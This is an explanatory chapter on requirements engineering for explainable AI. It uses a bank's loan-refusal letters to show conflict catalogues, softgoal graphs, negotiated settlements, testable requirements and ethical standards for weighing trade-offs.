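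Quality requirements seldom have a point at which they are fully met. An applicant can always understand more about her score, for example, and each added detail has a drawback for someone. Lawrence Chung and others, in a standard book on the subject, therefore call such wants *softgoals* and speak of *satisficing* them, the economist Herbert Simon's word for doing well enough. This makes conflicts easier to settle, because a design that neither side would have chosen may still satisfy both softgoals well enough, whereas absolute demands that exclude each other leave no solution.

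### A catalogue of what explanation helps and harms

Engineers often start from lists of known conflicts so they don't have to rediscover them on each project. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, compiled the first such list for explainability. They searched publications in computer science, philosophy and psychology by hand, which gave them 104 papers, and found another 125 by following references. Each researcher coded the papers independently, and they discussed any differences. They then held two workshops. In one, six philosophers and psychologists debated how to define explainability, and in the other, seven requirements engineers debated its effects.

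The resulting definition makes explainability relative to an aspect of the system, an addressee and a context. A system is explainable if an explainer gives the addressee information that enables her to understand that aspect in that context. A bank's system can therefore be explainable to loan officers but not to applicants.

The definition helps in reading a scenario from the second workshop, which Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2022) describe in *Supplementary Material for Journal Article "Explainable Software Systems"*. A bank called Tresor Holdings has often been suspected of using gender or ethnicity to judge creditworthiness. It wants new software that tells its employees, but not its customers, the most important factor behind a customer's score and what the customer would have to change. This requirement doesn't address the problem that led to it. The addressee is the employee, although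 the suspicion comes from outside the bank, and the employee would never find out if gender were the second most important factor.

The catalogue lists 57 qualities of a system that explainability can affect. Combining the literature and the workshop, it lists only helpful effects on 36 of them, only harmful effects on seven, and both on the other 14. The seven include trade secrets, development cost and adaptability. Explainability can make a lending system harder to adapt, for example, because when lending rules change, developers may have to update the part of the software that produces explanations as well as the part that scores applicants. The table shows some of the 14 qualities that explainability can either help or harm.

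| Quality | How explanation can help | How it can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Shows which inputs give away sensitive facts, so that developers can remove them | May itself disclose sensitive facts |
| Security | Helps users understand what actually protects them | Helps people attack or game the system |
| Accuracy | Helps developers improve the model | Developers may choose a less accurate model because it is easier to explain |
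| Users' efficiency | Helps users reach a judgement sooner | Takes time to read |
| Users' effectiveness | Helps users choose well | Can lead users to accept wrong advice |

How an explanation is designed often determines which of these effects occurs. In *Explainable software systems* (2022), Chazette, Brunotte and Speith use the example of a self-driving car that explains its choice of route. Before the trip, passengers have time to compare all the routes and the reasons for each. On the road, an explanation of a detour has to arrive early enough for them to choose a different exit, so a short spoken message may work better than a full comparison, which would distract them. At the bank, a chart that opens automatically with each of 40 files slows the loan officer down, but one she can open when a score looks odd may save her time.

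A plus sign in the catalogue means that explanation increases a quality, but the increase may not be good for everyone. Persuasiveness has a plus because explanations make people more likely to follow a system's recommendations. That suits a bank that wants its officers to use the system's scores, but not an applicant whose score is wrong.

The signs also don't indicate how large an effect is. The supplementary material cites five sources for a benefit to privacy and nine for a harm, with one source on both lists. For trust, it cites 100 for a benefit and 12 for a harm. These counts show how often authors mentioned an effect, and many of those authors had not measured it. The search ended in March 2020, before most of the experiments that measured how much explanations harm privacy. The catalogue works well as a checklist of questions to ask about the bank's system, but the bank has to find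 the answers elsewhere.

### Finding the parties and their wants

Suppose the bank has to decide what its refusal letters should contain. An engineer first lists everyone with a stake in the letters, including applicants, loan officers and the bank's managers. Past customers also belong on the list because the model learned from their records, but they are easy to miss because they aren't applying for anything. *Explainability as a non-functional requirement* (Chazette and Schneider, 2020) identifies six influences on requirements for explanations that the engineer can use as prompts: users' needs, cultural values, corporate values, laws, the field in which people use the system, and practical constraints such as money and time.

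She then asks each party what it wants, which can be difficult. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste et al., 2026) describes a "why-not mentality" in which people asked whether they would like an explanation tend to say yes because they aren't thinking of its drawbacks. An applicant who says she wants to see everything may give up on a chart with 20 bars. The engineer would learn more by showing her three sample letters and asking her to find the mistake in each. The paper also cites an industrial case study in which surveys collected the most needs, but many were repeats, while interviews found a greater number of distinct needs for the time spent.

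Requirements engineers need to break vague wants into specific ones before comparing them. For example, an applicant and a supervisor may both ask for fairness but need different information. The supervisor can get error rates directly from the bank, so what she wants doesn't conflict with keeping the applicant's letter short.

### Drawing the conflict

A *softgoal interdependency graph* is a diagram of wants and the options that affect them. Broad wants go at the top, the specific wants that make them up go below, and the options go at the bottom. Lines connect each option to the wants it affects, and a mark on each line shows whether the option helps or hurts. *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022), a survey, reports that Köhl and colleagues proposed using these graphs to model explainability alongside other quality requirements and so minimise conflicts.

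The bank is considering three kinds of letter. The first contains a full feature attribution, with an exact figure for each of the model's 20 inputs. The second gives the two main reasons in words. The third gives one counterfactual, namely how much smaller the loan would have to be, rounded to the nearest 500 euros. The table shows the same links as the bottom layer of the graph. Two plus signs mean the option helps a lot, two minus signs mean it hurts a lot, and 0 means it makes little difference.

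| Want | Held by | Full attribution | Two reasons | One counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot a wrong entry or an improper factor | Applicants | ++ | + | 0 |
| Know what to change | Applicants | 0 | 0 | ++ |
| Discuss a refusal in five minutes | Loan officers | − | + | + |
| Prevent gaming | Bank | − | 0 | 0 |
| Prevent copying of the model | Bank | −− | 0 | − |
| Keep their records private | Past customers | − | 0 | 0 |

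The engineer should write the reason for each mark next to it, so that others can dispute it. The counterfactual gets a 0 for gaming only because it concerns the size of the loan, and asking for less makes an applicant more likely to repay. A counterfactual about keeping her phone charged should get two minus signs, because she could do that without becoming more likely to repay.

If each plus counts as one point and each minus as minus one, the full attribution scores −3 and the other two letters score 2 each, but that tie depends on every mark being right. The counterfactual wins by a point if the developers decide that one rounded counterfactual is no real help to a rival, and the two reasons win if they decide that those reasons also show an applicant what to change. The totals also treat all six wants as equally important. The full attribution would win only if spotting mistakes counted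 more than six times as much as each of the others, as it might for someone refused because of a stranger's debts.

The graph is more useful for finding better options. The two reasons and the counterfactual help with different things, so a letter with both would score 3 if officers could still discuss it in five minutes. The graph also shows which facts to check. An engineer could replace two of the guesses with measurements by timing some conversations between officers and applicants and having someone try to copy the model from a few hundred letters.

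A design must meet legal duties however well it scores. If the bank has to tell an applicant which of her data it used and how, as the Court of Justice requires for automated decisions, then a letter with only two reasons or one counterfactual isn't enough. The parties can negotiate only over designs that meet these duties.

### Negotiating a settlement

Suppose a consumer organisation representing the applicants asks for full attributions, but the bank refuses because rivals could use them to copy its model. The parties have broadly three ways to settle such a conflict. They can choose one requirement over the other, weaken one or both, or apply each only in the circumstances where it matters.

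| Settlement | What the bank would write | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one | Letters give the two main reasons and no figures | Applicants don't learn about smaller factors |
| Weaken both | Letters list every input used and say whether it raised or lowered the score, and by a little or a lot; nobody can get more than three letters a year | Applicants don't get exact figures, and the bank reveals the direction of every effect |
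| Confine each | Letters give the two main reasons; if an applicant disputes her refusal, an independent adviser sees the full attribution in confidence | Applicants who don't complain learn less, and the bank has to trust the advisers |

The first settlement may be illegal in Europe if the decision counts as automated. The second looks the most promising for the applicant in the first section, whose age added 0.05 to her score. She would learn that her age had counted against her, and a rival would get only a rough picture of the model.

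The third settlement has a less obvious weakness, which is that it depends on people with good grounds for a dispute raising one. This applicant's letter would mention only her short employment history and the size of the loan, so she would have no reason to suspect that her age had played a part, and wouldn't ask an adviser to look. The bank could fix this by also sending the advisers a random sample of undisputed refusals.

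Parties often weaken a requirement by changing who receives something, how often, or in how much detail, and one side can lose much less from these changes than the other gains. The consumer organisation may care little about exact figures if applicants can see every input, and the bank may not much mind showing every input if nobody sees the figures. They can discover this only if each explains why it wants what it asked for. If both just defend their opening demands, they will probably end up with something like the two reasons, which gives the applicants less than the bank could have accepted.

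The engineer then records the settlement. *Integrating goals after prioritization and evaluation* (2014) provides a template in which each goal has an entry listing its source, the parties who benefit, the person responsible for it, its priority, and its stability, meaning how likely it is to change. A "conflict" link connects two goals when satisfying one hinders the other. It would also be sensible for the bank to record which options it rejected and why. If the bank later replaces its model with a published rule list, it no longer has a secret to protect, and the consumer organisation can cite the record when asking to reopen the settlement.

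### Requirements that someone can test

A settlement can fail if the parties word it vaguely. The bank and the consumer organisation might agree that letters must contain "appropriate explanations" because each imagines a different letter. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) tries to prevent this with a general requirement that has blanks for the target group, the context and what the system must explain.

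Obaidi and colleagues studied the wording of explainability requirements. They collected candidate properties of a good requirement from the literature and from interviews with three developers, and asked 20 practitioners to rate these properties. They then chose ten for a guideline, including that a requirement should allow only one interpretation, cover only one thing, and state a measurable criterion. They left out correctness, although the practitioners rated it highly, because nobody can tell from the text alone whether a requirement reflects what people need.

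They also built a tool that uses a language model to draft requirements and check them against the guideline. Six practitioners took an average of 1 minute 25 seconds per requirement with the tool, 23.5% less than the 1 minute 51 seconds they took without it. But they all used the tool second, after writing three requirements by hand, so some of the saving may come from practice. Eighteen developers rated the requirements, and their ratings showed no significant difference in quality. One of the tool's worst-rated requirements was for explanations that would make a mathematics app's interface easier to understand. It didn't specify which parts were hard to understand, when the explanations should appear or how to check whether they worked.

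The bank could replace its "appropriate explanations" with two requirements:

1. When the bank refuses a consumer loan, the letter names every input that raised the applicant's score by 0.05 or more.
2. In a test with 50 refused applicants, at least 40 can pick out these inputs from a list of ten after reading their letters.

A program can check the first. The second tests understanding, which is what makes a system explainable under the catalogue's definition. Letters that only 70% of refused applicants understood would still pass the second about 8% of the time by luck, but a larger sample would reduce that chance.

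Setting a precise number can also settle a conflict without anyone noticing. With a threshold of 0.05, the letter includes the fact that the applicant's age counted against her. If a developer raises the threshold to 0.10 to make letters shorter, the letter no longer mentions her age, yet the bank still meets a clear, testable requirement every time. The parties therefore need to negotiate the threshold rather than leave it to whoever writes the specification.

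### Whether practitioners use these methods

There is little evidence that companies handle explainability this way. In *How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?*, Chazette, Klünder and colleagues (2022) reviewed 79 papers, interviewed 19 practitioners and recommended six activities, including analyses of the parties and of trade-offs. They concluded that the activities are feasible in industry. But they had asked the practitioners to design a process for a fictitious maker of self-driving cars, with a list of suggested practices in front of them, so the interviews show that practitioners find the methods plausible but not that they use them.

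*Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (Habiba, Mauser and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary practice. Eight engineers and researchers at the lorry maker Daimler Truck applied existing methods to a real safety feature, Active Side Guard Assist, while thinking aloud. They had trouble from the start because they had different ideas of what an explanation was. When brainstorming, they drifted towards familiar topics such as performance and safety. The resulting requirements were vague and so hard to test, and participants spent much of the final check discussing the wording instead of whether the explanations would help anyone.

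Only two of the eight tried softgoal graphs. The graphs helped them reason about trade-offs, but were complex and hard to manage without a stable understanding of the system. That is a serious drawback, because engineers are supposed to use the method early, when they understand the system least. These results are preliminary and come from one company, and two people are too few to judge a method. The bank might find its graph easier to manage, since one with six wants and three letters is much simpler than one for a whole vehicle.

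The Daimler participants who checked the requirements against the law noticed a conflict between transparency and confidentiality, but had no legal expert to help them resolve it. No lorry drivers took part, and neither did any of the cyclists the feature is meant to protect. Affected people are missing from much of this research. Obaidi and colleagues used app reviews to represent users' needs, and almost all the participants in the workshops behind the catalogue were academics. Some participatory projects, like the one at the food charity in Pittsburgh, include affected people, but they take far more time than a workshop.

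When they are absent, somebody else fills in their rows of the graph, which affects the result. A developer who has never been refused a loan may give the two reasons a plus for spotting mistakes because they look clear to him, while an applicant who once spent months getting a wrong entry removed might give them a 0. The finished graph doesn't show who supplied the mark unless the engineer has recorded it.

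### Which settlement is just

Even a graph with accurate marks wouldn't show how to weigh the bank's secret against an applicant's chance of finding a mistake. Negotiation doesn't answer that question either, because its outcome depends on what each side can threaten or refuse. A bank that can refuse a deal altogether will get better terms than its applicants. Langer and colleagues assign the question of when a trade-off is justified to law and philosophy, each of which offers a standard the bank could try.

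European courts often use a test of *proportionality* when a measure that serves one interest restricts a right. They ask whether the measure has a legitimate aim, whether it helps achieve that aim, whether a less restrictive measure would work as well, and whether the burden is out of proportion to the benefit. Suppose the bank withholds all figures from applicants to stop rivals from copying its model. The aim is legitimate, and withholding the figures helps somewhat, although a rival can still learn from approvals and refusals. The bank may fail at the third step if a limit of three letters a year would protect the model equally well. This step resembles the search for a dominating design on the Pareto frontier, and an engineer can supply much of the evidence for it. The fourth step requires judging how much each interest matters, and judges may disagree.

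The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a standard that relies less on weighing totals. On his view, a principle is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it, and each person objects on her own behalf. Applying the standard means comparing options by the strongest complaint any individual has against each.

The two ways of counting can give different answers. Suppose secrecy lowers the bank's costs and saves each of its 100,000 borrowers 2 euros a year, but prevents 50 refused applicants from finding mistakes that cost each of them 1,500 euros a year. Secrecy saves 200,000 euros in total and costs 75,000, so a judge who added up the effects would allow it. On Scanlon's view the bank should disclose, because an applicant's complaint about losing 1,500 euros is much stronger than any borrower's complaint about losing 2.

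Scanlon's standard looks less attractive if disclosure is expensive for everyone. If it cost each borrower 1,400 euros, a refused applicant would still have the strongest individual complaint, and the bank would have to spend 140 million euros to save 50 people a total of 75,000. Few people would accept that, and philosophers who favour comparing individual complaints have long argued about how to account for the number of people affected. But if disclosure cost each borrower 2 euros, the borrowers could hardly call it unreasonable, and the bank would need another argument for keeping the figures secret.
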